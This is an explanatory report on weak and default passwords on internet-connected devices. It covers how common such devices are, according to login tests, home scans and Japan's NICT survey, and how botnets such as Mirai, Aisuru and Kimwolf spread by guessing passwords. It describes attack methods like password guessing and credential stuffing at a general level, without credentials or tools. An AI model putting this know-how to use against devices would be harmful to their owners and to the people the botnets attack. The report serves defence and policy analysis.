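# Weak passwords on internet-connected devices and what AI adds to their exploitation

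## How connected devices come to have weak passwords

A connected device is a product that joins a network, other than a general-purpose computer or phone. Examples include security cameras, home routers, video recorders, office firewalls, printers and washing machines. Governments define the category slightly differently. *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an impact assessment in which the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) made the case for a device-security law, includes smartphones as well as smart toys, door locks and smoke detectors. Nearly all of these products contain a small computer, and nearly all of those computers have a login.

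A credential is whatever a device or service accepts as proof of who is logging in, usually a username and password. Anyone who has it can do what the owner can, such as watch a camera's picture, erase a recorder's footage or change where a router sends traffic. An intruder can also use the device to reach everything else on the same network. DCMS reports that hackers broke into a North American casino in 2017 through an internet-connected thermometer in a fish tank and took about 10 gigabytes of business data. Public accounts give few details about the exact weakness, so the break-in can't confidently be attributed to a weak password.

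### How a stranger reaches the login

A home router normally blocks connections that start from outside, so strangers can't reach a camera behind it. An exposed device is one whose login anyone on the internet can reach. Routers and firewalls are at particular risk because they sit at the edge of the network, and some have a settings page that can be reached from the internet. Cameras and recorders become exposed when an owner who wants to watch from work opens a path through the router. Some routers open the path automatically when a device requests it, through a feature called Universal Plug and Play. *Easier Said Than Done* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2023) compared official advice in three countries and found that the US and Dutch governments both advise people to turn off this feature and remote management of the router. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security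 Agency (CISA, 2024) and the FBI asked router makers to keep the settings page on the local network by default, after Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, had been compromising small-office routers.

Many newer products instead connect outward to the maker's cloud service, where the owner logs in with an app. The device then needs no login that faces the internet, so a stranger has to get into the owner's account. That leaves two passwords, one on the device and one for the account, and people often confuse them. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people in the Netherlands a card with the standard government advice to change the default password, and asked them to try it on bestselling devices. In 50 of 84 attempts the participant ended up at the password for the cloud account, and in 49 of those 50 concluded that the job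 was done. In another 33 attempts the participant found no password setting at all, and in the remaining one the participant reached a password on the device itself.

### Four kinds of weak credential

A default password is the one a device has when it leaves the factory, and it is universal when every unit of a model shares it. For example, a wireless camera may come with a quick-start leaflet that gives the username and password to type on first use. The same leaflet is in every box, and often on the maker's website, so the password is public from the day the camera goes on sale. According to the IoT Security Foundation's *Consumer IoT Security Guidance*, compromising one such device compromises every device with the same password. Attackers can then break in by password guessing, which means trying a short list of common or default passwords on a login until one works. The Mirai program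 took over cameras and routers this way in 2016.

Owners and installers also choose poor passwords. Thorman (2026), in *When your IoT Device Logs in as Admin, It's too Late!*, describes a routine check at work that found a newly installed security system guarding sensitive material. Someone had changed its password to one just as easy to guess and had not changed the administrator's username. The system was also on the wrong part of the network, where ordinary staff computers could reach it. Thorman mentions no break-in, but an intruder on any one of those computers could have tried the login, so a device that does not face the internet is not necessarily safe.

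A built-in credential is a password or key fixed in the product's software. *CWE-798*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, includes the example of an internet-connected pet feeder with a fixed password for remote login. Every unit of a product has the same built-in credential, the owner usually cannot change or disable it, and even a professional administrator may have trouble noticing it. Anyone who obtains the software can often extract the password from it. The distinction between built-in credentials and universal defaults is not always clear. CISA's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023) describes the same industrial controllers both as "hardcoded" with a four-digit password and as shipping with a static default.

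Credentials can also leak, meaning that outsiders obtain valid ones, for example from a breach or a stolen configuration file. Suppose a parent sets up a baby monitor's cloud account with the email address and password they already use at an online shop. If the shop's customer database leaks, criminals can try the same emails and passwords at other services, including the monitor's. This is a password reuse attack, also called credential stuffing. It can work even if the password is long and random and the monitor has no defect.

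### What an owner can fix

An owner can replace a poor password in a minute. They can also change a leaked password if they learn of the leak, and multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof besides the password) means the stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. If the credential is built into the device, the owner can only wait for an update from the maker, keep strangers from reaching the login, or get rid of the device.

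In principle, owners can usually change universal default passwords, but many products have no screen or keypad, which, as DCMS points out, makes this harder. A survey DCMS commissioned in late 2020 found that only one in five consumers check their devices for default passwords. Those who do check may find no guidance on changing them. When van Harten and colleagues went through manuals, maker websites and search results for 40 products in 2023, they found none to which all four standard pieces of advice applied (change the default password, use different passwords for different devices, install updates, automate updates). For 36 of the 40, the materials supported at most two, typically the ones about updates.

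Newer products appear to do better. Van Harten and colleagues found no shared factory password on any of the six bestsellers in the 2026 experiment. The printer had a PIN unique to the unit, on a label inside the cartridge door, and the camera's local account was off until the owner created one. Six products do not represent the whole market, and the researchers caution that failing to find a password does not prove there is none. Still, the result suggests that the problem is largely in the installed base, meaning the devices already sold and still in use. Homes will contain both old and new designs for years, and generic advice gives owners no way to tell which they have.

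### Why makers and installers leave it that way

The usual reason for giving every unit the same password is to simplify either manufacturing or the administrator's work of installation, according to MITRE's *CWE-1392*. The factory can install one software image, a complete copy of the device's software, on every unit without changes. With a different password for each unit, the manufacturer has to generate each one, write it to the right device and print it on the right label, and a mix-up locks a customer out of a new camera. A known default probably also reduces support calls, because someone who forgets their password can reset the device and log in with the one in the leaflet.

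This convenience may not matter much. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that makers mostly described the new British security requirements, including unique passwords, as straightforward to implement. Only 33 of the 394 makers on the researchers' list took part, and some that declined feared the consequences of admitting non-compliance, so the sample probably leans towards conscientious makers. But if they find the work easy, difficulty is a poor explanation for why others don't do it. A better explanation is that makers gain little from it.

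According to *Security Update Labels* (2019), makers lack the incentive to secure their products because consumers cannot compare the security of one with another. DCMS cites a survey of 6,482 people in which about half put security among their top four considerations when buying a smart device. Of the 3,317 who did not, 72% said they expected it to be built in already. A maker that spends money on security therefore competes with makers that spend nothing, and buyers may assume that all of their products are secure.

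The harm also falls on people other than the device's owner. A compromised camera usually goes on working, so its owner doesn't notice that it is helping to attack a stranger. In October 2016 hijacked devices attacked Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system, and knocked Twitter, Netflix and PayPal offline. According to the DCMS assessment, Dyn lost about 8% of the web domains that had relied on it. The devices' owners lost little by comparison, since researchers at the University of California estimated that they paid about $115,000 in total for the electricity and bandwidth used. DCMS gives two counts of the devices, roughly 100,000 and roughly 600,000, so the owners paid between 19 cents and $1.15 per device.

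*Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (2019) uses connected devices to model a negative externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. The maker can spend more to make a device more secure, and the buyer can put effort into protecting it. Both could prevent damage to the rest of the internet, but neither has much reason to do so. A regulator can set minimum security standards for makers or fine owners whose hacked devices take part in attacks, but either measure risks raising prices and reducing sales.

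Makers gain more from short development cycles than from strong security, according to *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts* (2018), and DCMS describes a race to be first to market in which security loses out to features, size and small savings. Often no single firm takes responsibility for security, because the company selling the device may have bought the hardware, software and cloud service from others. In *WHY is consumer IoT insecure?* (2018), Munro drew on four years of conversations with device makers and their suppliers as a security tester. By far the most common explanation was that the firm thought someone else was handling security, or did not know about it.

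Installers have the same motives to a lesser degree. Their customer wants a working camera system today, and a familiar password makes the next service visit easier. Thorman blames unchanged passwords on the excitement of getting a new device running, and recommends that organisations have a fixed process for changing credentials, whoever installs the device. CISA cites years of evidence that relying on thousands of customers to change their passwords is insufficient, and asks manufacturers to stop shipping devices with shared passwords.

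Devices with weak passwords can stay in use for years. DCMS cites research by the consumer group Which? that found people expect a smart washing machine to last about 10 years and a smart fridge about 11. Of the appliance brands Which? asked, Samsung promised at least two years of updates and Miele ten, while few others could give a minimum. Which? also examined 253 connected products between 2019 and 2021, and only four clearly stated how long updates would last. Old devices often stay in circulation too. In a 2019 survey, people mostly gave them to family or friends, kept them at home or resold them, and throwing them away was the least popular choice.

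### Passwords and software flaws

An attacker who logs in with a weak credential gets the same access as the device's owner. A known software flaw, by contrast, is a published defect that lets an attacker in without a valid password, and an update usually fixes it. DSIT reports that the security company Kaspersky named cracking weak passwords and exploiting flaws in network services as the two main ways attackers infect connected devices.

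Weak passwords and flaws that bypass the login have few remedies in common. A strong password does nothing against a flaw that bypasses the login. In 2019 consultants at the security firm F-Secure found a way to pick a smart lock, and because the maker had no means of updating it, owners who wanted to be safe had to take it off the door. Updates, in turn, don't protect a camera whose password is public. Built-in credentials belong partly to both groups, since the attacker logs in with a valid password but the fix is normally an update. Keeping the login off the internet helps against both problems, which is why advice to owners and makers so often mentions it.

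### Terms for the attacks

A botnet is a large group of compromised devices that one operator controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. Operators use botnets to flood websites with traffic, as in the attack on Dyn, and to find more devices to take over.

A honeypot is a decoy device that a researcher sets up to record attacks. Thorman's honeypot logged 44,269 failed logins and 1,286 successful ones over eight days in January 2026. Of the failures, 18,846 shared one digital fingerprint, which strongly suggests a botnet. Because honeypots like this one let some attackers in on purpose so the researcher can watch what they do next, the success rate doesn't show how many real devices would have let them in.

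In an AI-assisted attack, a person uses an AI model to write tools, plan or interpret results. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions on computers by itself, choosing each step based on the result of the last. An attack can involve both when a person starts an agent and occasionally steers it.

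## How many exposed devices accept a known password

The direct way to count the real devices that would let a stranger in is to try a known password on each one. In most countries this is a crime without the owner's consent, even if the tester logs out immediately. Researchers have therefore seldom done it, and many published figures count something easier to observe, such as traffic that reaches a sensor or attacks that a security product blocks.

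### A worldwide login test in 2010

Cui and Stolfo (2010), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices*, did test logins, across about 3.2 billion internet addresses in 193 countries. They looked for 73 types of device whose factory password anyone could find in a manual or with a web search. When their program recognised a device, it tried that model's default password, noted the result and disconnected. Of the 3,912,574 devices it recognised, 540,435 accepted the password and gave full control, which is 13.8%. The rate varied a great deal by type:

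| Type of device | Devices recognised | Accepted the default password |
|---|---|---|
| Video-conferencing units | 43,349 | 55.4% |
| Office equipment, such as printers | 132,991 | 41.2% |
| Cameras and surveillance | 5,080 | 39.7% |
| Modems and set-top boxes from internet providers | 1,362,347 | 27.0% |
| Internet telephone adapters | 104,827 | 15.3% |
| Home networking | 445,147 | 7.7% |
| Power-management controllers | 7,429 | 7.2% |
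| Business network equipment | 1,689,245 | 2.0% |

Equipment from internet providers made up 68% of the 540,435 devices the program logged into. More than 300,000 of them belonged to two providers in Asia, and without those devices the overall rate would have been about half as high. A worldwide rate can therefore depend heavily on what a couple of companies install in their customers' homes. The camera figure comes from only about 5,000 devices, found before cheap home cameras became common.

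Cui and Stolfo call their count a conservative lower bound, and it does leave out military networks, models outside the 73 types and weak passwords that owners chose. The 13.8% rate, however, is probably higher than the rate among all exposed devices, because the 3.9 million devices behind it include only models known to have a public default password. They exclude, for example, a video-conferencing unit that used its own serial number as the password.

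In April 2010 the researchers retested 102,896 devices that had accepted a default password in December 2009. Of the 54,429 they could still reach, 52,661 (96.75%) still accepted it. Some of the other 48,467 may have been switched off or moved to a new address, but some owners may have fixed the problem by taking the login off the internet, so the true repair rate could be higher than the 3.25% found among reachable devices. In a later paper, *Reflections on the Engineering and Operation of a Large-Scale Embedded Device Vulnerability Scanner*, the same two researchers reported finding more than 1.1 million easily entered devices over a year.

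Cui and Stolfo maintained that such research was neither unethical nor illegal under US law. They published a web page explaining the project and let networks opt out. Network operators started 36 email conversations with them, of which 14 led to a request for exclusion and seven were hostile. Researchers in other countries might be prosecuted for similar work, which is one reason later studies used other methods.

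### Inside 15.5 million homes in 2018

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Considered*, avoided the problem by working with the antivirus company Avast, whose customers can scan their own home networks for insecure devices. They analysed scans that users started themselves in December 2018, after Avast had told them about the data sharing and let them opt out. The scans covered 83 million devices, including computers and phones, in 15.5 million homes. The scanner tried about 200 common or default logins on file-transfer services, Telnet (an old remote-control service) and some web settings pages.

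The share of devices that accept a weak password depends on the login tested. Only 1.2% of all routers accepted one for file transfer and 0.2% for Telnet, largely because most routers offered neither service. Among surveillance devices that offered Telnet, 10.7% accepted a weak password. Weak passwords were more common on settings pages. The scanner could test 2.5 million routers made by TP-Link, the most common router maker in the data, and 1.2 million of them, nearly half, had a guessable password.

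The share of routers with a guessable password varied by region even within one brand. Fewer than 17% of TP-Link's routers in North America had one, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the brands people buy do not fully explain regional differences. They don't establish the other causes, which could include different models, internet providers and setup habits.

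A stranger can use a guessable password on a settings page only if they can reach the page. Kumar and colleagues compared their data for one day in January 2019 with a scan by Censys, which records internet-facing services, and found that only 3.4% of routers had a web page that outsiders could reach. Of these exposed routers, 51.2% had a weak password or a known software flaw, compared with 25.8% of routers that outsiders could not reach.

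About 3% of homes were visible from outside, so roughly 1.5% had a router that was both reachable and weak in one of these ways. That figure is best treated as an upper limit on the share of homes with a weak router password exposed to the internet, because it includes software flaws and the weak login may not have been the one facing the internet.

The sample includes only homes with Avast's software on a Windows computer, and nobody knows whether antivirus users are more or less careful than other people. Avast also tells users about the problems it finds, so some had probably fixed their devices before the December scan. Kumar and colleagues think this may make the homes look safer than homes in general.

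### Japan's monthly test

Japan dealt with the legal obstacle through an amendment that took effect in November 2018. The amendment tasked the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research body, with surveying the country's connected devices, initially for five years. NICT may enter passwords on other people's devices only after the communications minister approves its plan. The programme, called NOTICE, began in February 2019. According to NICT's *Finding vulnerable IoT devices in Japan*, the institute tries several hundred simple or factory-default username and password pairs on devices that allow logins from the internet. It reports successful logins to internet providers, which warn the owners.

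In August 2020 the survey covered about 110 million addresses at 62 providers, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *IoT機器調査及び利用者への注意喚起（NOTICE）*. The number of providers had grown to 96 by December 2025. Since 2024 NICT has also looked for devices with software flaws and devices that are already infected.

In April 2025, NICT observed about 125 million addresses and found 14,667 with an easily guessed login, about one in 8,500, according to *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況*, a presentation to a government committee (Eto 衛藤, 2025).

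Cui and Stolfo's count is about one in 6,000 addresses. The two rates are surprisingly close for tests 15 years apart, but that doesn't mean nothing has changed, because the tests differed. Cui and Stolfo tested one default password per model. NICT tries far more on each device, which should raise its rate, but it had also been sending warnings for six years, which should lower it. In addition, 80% of the devices Cui and Stolfo got into were in Asia.

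NOTICE also misses some devices. It counts only addresses at participating providers, and only those that use IPv4, the older kind of internet address. It also can't log in to devices infected with certain malware. *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明* (2024), a study of how likely the devices NOTICE finds are to be abused, reports that Mirai and its variants shut down the Telnet login after infecting a device. A device infected through its weak password can therefore drop out of the count.

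Eto measures part of this gap. Separate sensors detected up to 1,011 infected devices a day in April 2025. Adding all of them would raise the count by about 7%, but the sensors detect only Mirai-type infections that are actively searching for new devices to infect.

A successful login doesn't always reveal what kind of device it is. From the start of the programme, NICT could log in to a distinctive group of devices but couldn't identify them, so it couldn't warn anyone about them. It traced the installer and learned that they were flow meters only after its sensors had detected some of them spreading malware.

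One product can also distort the total, as happened in 2010. In March 2022, a preliminary test of web logins succeeded on more than 4,000 devices at a single provider. All of them were models from one manufacturer that the provider had given to customers. The provider had corrected them by early May.

According to Eto, between 83% and 96% of the devices NICT finds with guessable logins went on sale in 2019 or earlier, before a Japanese security standard for such products took effect. *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima [高嶋], 2026), a talk on why security lags behind the growth of connected devices, reports that in December 2025 fewer than 10% of the devices NICT could enter through a web page had gone on sale since the standard took effect. This fits the results of the Dutch experiment with current bestsellers.

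By January 2025, however, NICT had also found 57 models released since 2020, 45 of which held a certificate for the standard. Some let the owner keep the factory password by choosing a "change later" option. Others accepted passwords of eight characters or fewer, or did not require a mix of character types, and owners had chosen weak passwords.

### What sensors and honeypots count

NICT also monitors about 284,000 unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact them, so almost all the traffic they receive comes from malware, attackers, misconfigured machines or researchers scanning the internet. Inoue (井上, 2026), in *サイバーセキュリティ研究所ダイジェスト*, a summary of the institute's work, reports about 701 billion packets (small units of network traffic) in 2025. That is about 2.5 million per address, or one every 13 seconds, and nearly five times the 2016 figure. Excluding research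 scans, at least a third of the traffic in both 2024 and 2025 was aimed at connected devices.

The sensors never reply to visitors, so they can't show which password a visitor would have tried or whether any device would have accepted it. More attackers, more infected machines or more repetition would each raise the count, even if the number of devices with weak passwords stayed the same. Part of the growth comes from organisations that scan the internet for research. *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026), from JPCERT/CC, the Japanese centre that coordinates responses to computer incidents, draws on similar sensors and also forecasts that attacks on specific products will continue.

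Thorman's honeypot, a decoy that answers connections, received a login attempt about every 15 seconds. At that rate, someone will probably try the right password quite soon on an exposed device that uses a universal default. Whether that takes minutes or weeks depends on how common the model is and whether its password is on attackers' lists. A decoy at a single address can't show how long it takes or how many such devices exist.

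### Passwords and software flaws compared

Security companies see attacks on real homes, but only on their customers' homes. Bitdefender's *The 2025 IoT Security Landscape Report* (2025), produced with the router maker Netgear, covers 6.1 million homes in the United States, Australia and Europe from January to September 2025. The average home had 22 connected devices, including phones and computers, and faced 29 attacks a day. Netgear had reported 10 a day from the 2024 edition.

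The apparent tripling is uncertain because the report's totals, 13.6 billion attacks on 6.1 million homes over nine months, come to about eight per home per day, not 29. Both figures could be right if many homes joined late in the period, but Bitdefender doesn't say whether they did. More than 93% of the attacks its network defence intercepted were scans, which only check whether a device responds. If the same mix applies to the 29 daily attacks, about 27 of them were scans.

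In Bitdefender's breakdown, 99.43% of the problems are known software flaws, 0.30% involve a login method that sends passwords without encryption, and 0.27% are weak passwords. These figures don't show that break-ins using passwords have become rare, for several reasons.

It isn't clear what the percentages count. The chart's title refers to types of vulnerability, but the text beside it refers to attacks. The first three device software flaws the report lists are all defects in the core of the Linux operating system, of a kind normally useful only to someone who can already run programs on the device. If the chart counts flaws present on devices, a camera with 40 such defects and one public password would be recorded as 98% software flaws, even though a stranger would get in through the password.

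If the chart counts attacks, it still counts attempts, not break-ins. Suppose attackers send 997 exploits to patched devices, and all of them fail. They also make three login attempts with the right password, and all three succeed. Software flaws would then account for 99.7% of the attacks but none of the break-ins. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because sending an exploit takes almost no effort, so attackers send it to everything, including devices it can't affect.

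Detection probably skews the figures further towards exploits, because a security product can recognise a known exploit by its pattern, while a login with the correct password looks much like the owner logging in. The customers are also unusual in having a router with security software. Cameras that still use a factory password and that their owners have deliberately opened to the internet may be rarer in this group than elsewhere.

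Japan's figures show the opposite. In April 2025 NICT found 14,667 addresses with guessable logins, about three and a half times the 4,119 with high-risk software flaws. This comparison is also uneven, because NICT tests passwords by logging in but infers flaws from the device's model. It looks up the models it can identify in a database of selected serious flaws, so it will miss devices it can't identify and flaws that are not on the list.

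Measuring what share of break-ins begin with a password would require examining compromised devices and working out how the intruder entered each one. Kumar and colleagues found that, of 500,716 homes that Avast's customers scanned on one day in January 2019, 1,865 (0.37%) were also sending out scans that suggested an infection. Known flaws were more common in those homes (62%) than in the others (46.8%). But only two flaws were clearly over-represented, both affecting Windows computers, and the researchers could not tell why any particular home had been compromised.

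The evidence doesn't give a reliable ratio, but it does show that both weaknesses are common enough to matter. The Bitdefender report records 4.6 billion blocked attempts to exploit published flaws over nine months. Bitdefender describes the vast majority of the flaws as known and already fixed, which is a good reason to install updates but doesn't show whether a device's password is safe.

### How common the weakness is now

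NICT has the best current evidence because it tested actual logins across a whole country's main networks. It found that about one address in 8,500 had a device that accepted a guessable password. If the same rate held across the 3.2 billion addresses that Cui and Stolfo covered, the worldwide total would be about 380,000 devices.

That estimate is more likely too low than too high, because Japan has been warning owners since 2019 and its product standard has kept most new models out of the count. Most countries have not tested their citizens' devices, and Kumar and colleagues found large differences between regions. The estimate also excludes infected devices that no longer accept a login. If the true rate elsewhere were ten times Japan's, the total would be nearly four million.

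A reasonable estimate is therefore that a few hundred thousand to a few million exposed devices would accept a default or easily guessed password. The lower end is based on direct tests, and the upper end is a judgement. The number could be higher, since up to 1.5% of homes in the 2019 study had a reachable router with either a weak password or a known flaw, over 100 times NICT's rate per address. But that figure is seven years old and combines the two problems.

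The share of exposed devices that accept a known password is even less certain. The 13.8% from 2010 applied to models already known to have public defaults, and NICT's 125 million refers to addresses rather than devices that offer a login. Today's share is probably lower for new products but not much lower for old ones. It also varies so much by type, maker and provider that an average would be of little use to the owner of a particular camera.

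The range leaves out two groups. The first is devices that have a weak password but that outsiders can't reach. These are probably far more numerous than those counted, judging by the 1.2 million TP-Link routers in the home study, and an intruder who is already on the network can use them. The second is devices whose good password has leaked. NTT Security analysed credentials leaked from Fortinet firewalls in 2026 and found many very complex passwords among them. A test that tries default and common passwords would not have flagged the firewalls with those complex passwords.

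## Botnets that spread by guessing passwords

A few hundred thousand devices with known passwords are enough for a powerful botnet. The Mirai program appeared on 1 August 2016 and controlled between 200,000 and 300,000 devices by September. At that stage it spread only by guessing passwords, with each infected device searching for others that accepted a default login.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the botnet's history from seven months of internet traffic, about 1,000 copies of the malware and records from the companies it attacked. They concluded that beginners' techniques could capture enough cheap devices to threaten even some of the best-defended targets.

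### How fast Mirai grew

The researchers tracked Mirai by monitoring traffic to 4.7 million unused internet addresses, a method NICT also uses in Japan. They recorded 116.2 billion connection attempts carrying Mirai's distinctive mark, which unrelated traffic would have produced by chance about 86 times in the whole period.

These attempts came from 55.4 million internet addresses, but the botnet had far fewer devices, because home connections often change address and one camera can appear under many. Antonakakis and colleagues instead counted the devices active at the start of each hour, which peaked at about 600,000. Police and security companies mostly don't explain how they counted the devices in later botnets, so the figures may not be comparable.

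Mirai infected 834 devices in its first minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. At first the number doubled roughly every 75 minutes, slower than computer worms of the early 2000s such as Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (9 minutes). The researchers suggest that Mirai spread more slowly because the devices were slow, the short password list often failed, or the server that installed the malware couldn't keep up.

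Mirai's list had 62 pairs of usernames and passwords. BASHLITE, an older family of malware, used only six usernames and 14 passwords, all generic. Mirai's list included most of those, along with the factory logins of particular cameras, recorders, routers and printers.

Restarting an infected device, such as a camera, removed Mirai, but the device kept the same password and could be infected again.

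### Which devices Mirai infected

Most of the devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. The researchers could identify the type or maker of the device for only 31.5% of the responses they collected, partly because Mirai shut down some of the services that would have revealed what a device was. The makers they saw most often were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik.

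On 21 September 2016, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infected devices. As in the 2010 login test, a few companies accounted for much of the total. Ten networks had 44.3% of the infections, and Telefónica Colombia alone had 11.9%. By the end of February 2017, the number of infected devices on Telefónica's Colombian network had fallen by 38,589, or 98.5%. The researchers think some network operators had acted, since thousands of owners changing their passwords separately would be unlikely to cause such a steep drop.

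### The attack on Dyn

Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices at once send a target more traffic than it can handle. On 21 September 2016 they attacked Krebs on Security, Brian Krebs's cybercrime news site, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. That was 35 times the average size of the 269 attacks on the site since July 2012. The site was offline for almost four days, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Satori’ IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (2019). To check that Mirai was responsible, Antonakakis and colleagues took a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses and found that 96.4% matched addresses they had seen searching for new victims.

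The attack on Dyn came a month later, on 21 October. Dyn translated website names into internet addresses for its customers, so when it failed, people couldn't reach sites that were working normally. The attack disrupted Amazon, GitHub and Reddit as well as Twitter, Netflix and PayPal. The researchers recorded 23 attack orders over about six hours. Some also targeted addresses belonging to Sony's PlayStation network, and all the Dyn addresses under attack served PlayStation. The same botnet was attacking Xbox Live and other game servers that day. The researchers therefore think the attacker was after gaming companies and that the disruption to everyone else was incidental.

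"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" helps explain the two device counts that DCMS gives for this attack, 100,000 and 600,000. Dyn supplied a list of 107,464 attacking addresses, of which 71% matched Mirai, so other machines may have taken part. The larger number is probably the combined peak of all Mirai botnets, which came in late November, about five weeks after the attack.

Between September 2016 and February 2017, Mirai's operators launched 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, including Dyn. The targets ranged from Minecraft servers to a Russian cooking blog, and half were in the United States. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, which was attacked 616 times.

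In December 2017 the U.S. Justice Department announced that Paras Jha, 21, Josiah White, 20, and Dalton Norman, 21, had pleaded guilty to conspiracy for operating Mirai. One of them also admitted attacking Rutgers University's network. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that Jha and White had founded a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks.

### What the release of the code did

On 30 September 2016, three weeks before the attack on Dyn, Mirai's source code appeared on a public hacking forum. From then on, anyone who could set up a server could run their own version. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. One group attacked Krebs on Security and another attacked Dyn. The researchers extracted 48 different login lists, with 371 passwords in total, from the copies they collected. *Tracking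 Mirai variants* (2018) drew on more than 32,000 samples of the malware.

The operators were competing for the same devices. Even before the release, Mirai stopped rival malware on a device it infected and closed the login it had used to get in, so that nobody else could follow. Operators also attacked each other directly. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers the researchers tracked.

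Botnets continue to compete with each other. Krebs on Security (2026) describes several new botnets competing for the same vulnerable devices, and FlyLegit, a botnet active since late 2025, shuts down rival programs on the devices it infects.

### Adding software flaws

At the end of November 2016, some operators began exploiting a known software flaw in home routers as well as guessing passwords. The number of infected devices rose from between 200,000 and 300,000 to a peak of about 600,000, and the attack caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company. Police arrested a suspect in February 2017.

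The flaw brought in devices from European networks that Mirai had hardly touched, such as Eircom in Ireland and TalkTalk in Britain, but that gain had reversed by 10 December. Deutsche Telekom fixed its routers quickly because it could repair them remotely, which nobody could do for many of the cameras and recorders with default passwords. A software flaw can therefore add devices to a botnet faster than password guessing, but the botnet's operator may also lose them faster.

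Later botnets relied on software flaws to different degrees. Three people built Satori from Mirai's released code in 2017, and it infected about 100,000 routers, recorders and cameras through such flaws. Its operators kept adding ways to exploit other flaws and infected up to 700,000 systems in total, according to Krebs on Security. One operator, a 21-year-old from Washington state, pleaded guilty in 2019.

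Mozi, which appeared in 2019, spread through weak passwords and old security flaws. ESET, a Slovak security company, estimated that it infected hundreds of thousands of devices a year. It had no central server for police to seize. Its activity collapsed in August 2023, after someone with the operators' private signing key sent the infected devices an instruction to shut the malware down. ESET suspected either Mozi's creators or Chinese police working with them.

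### Larger attacks from faster devices

Rapper Bot began in 2021 and used video recorders and home routers to carry out attacks. Between April and August 2025, its customers carried out more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims in over 80 countries, according to *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, 2025). The attacks commonly reached two to three terabits (trillions of bits) per second. Prosecutors estimated that a 30-second attack at over two terabits per second might cost a victim between $500 and $10,000. They did not explain whether Rapper Bot spread by guessing passwords or by exploiting flaws.

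Rapper Bot's attack produced more than three times the traffic of Mirai's attack on Krebs on Security, though Rapper Bot had only about 65,000 to 95,000 devices, far fewer than Mirai had at the time. If every device took part in both attacks, each Mirai device sent two or three megabits per second and each Rapper Bot device sent between 21 and 46. Some of Mirai's devices were probably idle, but faster home connections and more capable devices probably explain much of the difference. Weak devices can therefore do more damage in total even as their number falls.

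The Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024. Cloudflare, which filters attack traffic for more than a fifth of the web, estimated that it had between one and four million devices in the third quarter of 2025. The botnet's largest attack in that period reached 29.7 terabits per second.

In October 2025 Aisuru's network was used to start another botnet, Kimwolf. Kimwolf's operators had found a way to infect devices behind home routers, including digital photo frames and web cameras. The botnet infected more than a million devices, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*. In January 2026 the security company Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf was using. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but operators of other botnets copied the method.

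Public accounts of Kimwolf don't mention password guessing, but its method makes weak passwords behind home routers more dangerous, because malware that can reach devices inside a home network can also guess their weak passwords. The estimate of exposed devices leaves these devices out.

The largest attack on record measured 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs on Security (Cloudflare, *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*). DigiCert (2026) links it to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Cloudflare's reports for the first nine months of 2026 mention no larger attack.

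### Arrests and seizures in 2025 and 2026

US investigators searched the home of Rapper Bot's developer in Oregon on 6 August 2025 and took control of the botnet. Two weeks later, companies that track botnet attacks had seen no more from it. The developer signed a plea agreement on 21 August 2026 and faces a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026), a local news site. He had yet to enter the plea before a judge.

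On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. US authorities seized internet domains and servers that the operators had used to control them. *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, 2026) reports more than three million infected devices, over 200,000 attack orders from Aisuru and 90,000 from JackSkid.

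In April, police in 21 countries acted against attack-for-hire services, targeting more than 75,000 users, taking down 53 domains and arresting four people, according to Cloudflare (2026). On 20 May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that some of Kimwolf's victims lost more than a million dollars, and that prosecutors also accuse the man of ordering a false emergency call against Synthient's founder. A court has not yet decided whether he is guilty.

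The effect of these actions on the number of attacks is hard to judge. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the action against the four botnets may explain the fall in the third quarter, but the timing fits poorly because the servers were seized in March and the number of attacks this large then rose sixfold. The operations in April and May are at least as plausible a cause. Even after the fall, there were nearly twice as many of these attacks as in the first quarter.

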